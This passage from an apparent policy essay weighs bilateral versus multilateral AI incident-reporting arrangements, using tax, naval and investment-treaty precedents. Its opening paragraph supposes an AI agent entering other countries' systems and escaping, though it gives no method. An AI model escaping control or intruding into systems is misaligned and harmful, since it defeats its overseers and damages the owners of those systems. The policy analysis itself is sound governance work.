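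The inequality in evidence is harder to remove. B reads transcripts because A values B's help, while C receives only a form. The members could guarantee every country whose systems an agent has entered at least the indicators and the part of the log that concerns its own systems. Developers could hardly object that this reveals a rival's secrets, since the logged events took place on the victim's own systems. But C would still learn nothing about how the agent escaped.

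Finally, each repair makes the office less minimal. With a matching service, a right to follow up with governments and a power to mark entries as unconfirmed, it starts to resemble the body that Washington rejected. The founding text could list these functions and require every member's consent to add another, but one government could then block a sensible change after a disaster.

### Whether pairs grow into a wider body

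Supporters of bilateral exchange often present it as a first step. The best argument for this is that the two countries have to build things that a wider body would also need. Triolo told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold, and probably dedicated technical staff. Adding a third country would then be much easier. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a related point about sharing among organisations. It argues that a dedicated organisation could be far more effective than separate efforts, but that smaller projects, such as a common list of incident types or methods for sharing reports anonymously, could make one easier to establish.

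Tax reporting is a good precedent. From 2010 the United States demanded that foreign banks report their American customers' accounts, and it made separate agreements about this with more than 100 governments. In 2014 the OECD adapted this model into a common standard, and more than 100 countries and territories now exchange account data under it. Naval safety agreements developed in a similar but looser way. The American and Soviet agreement of 1972 led to similar agreements between other pairs of countries, and in 2014 the navies of 21 countries, including the United States and China, approved a common code for unplanned encounters at sea.

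The tax example also supports the opposite view. The United States never joined the common standard, because its own agreements already gave it most of what it wanted. A powerful country with good bilateral exchanges has little reason to join a wider system. The pressure behind the tax agreements was also unusual, since banks that refused faced a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States. No country without frontier developers can threaten American AI companies with anything so costly.

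Investment treaties are a clearer case of bilateral agreements replacing a wider one. Governments have signed well over 2,000 bilateral investment treaties since 1959, while OECD negotiations for a single multilateral agreement collapsed in 1998. Each treaty had its own wording and defenders, and a government that had won good terms from a weaker partner did not want to reopen them. Governments could likewise agree on AI reporting forms in pairs and never adopt a common one.

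A pair of countries may also take on more ambitious goals without adding members. On 20 November, President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI, "the two of us", but gave no details (WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026)). Two powers that set rules for each other may later invite other countries to adopt them, or may see no need to include others.

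Schwab and colleagues report two predictions about how wider coordination might come about. Chatham House, a British research institute, expects it to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. Other observers expect "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually become shared standards. Both predictions give some reason to start with pairs, because a working exchange would be one of the few institutions available after a crisis.

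The precedents suggest that bilateral agreements lead to common rules more readily than to a common authority. Tax officials ended up with a shared standard and navies with a shared code, but neither group got a common investigator. Bilateral AI exchanges are therefore more likely to lead to something like the mixed design than to a universal body with the right to read logs. Even that would require the first agreements to use a form that other countries can adopt, let new members join without renegotiating every agreement, and allow each side to file a short entry with a central office. Negotiators can add such clauses easily while there are only two or three agreements to change.
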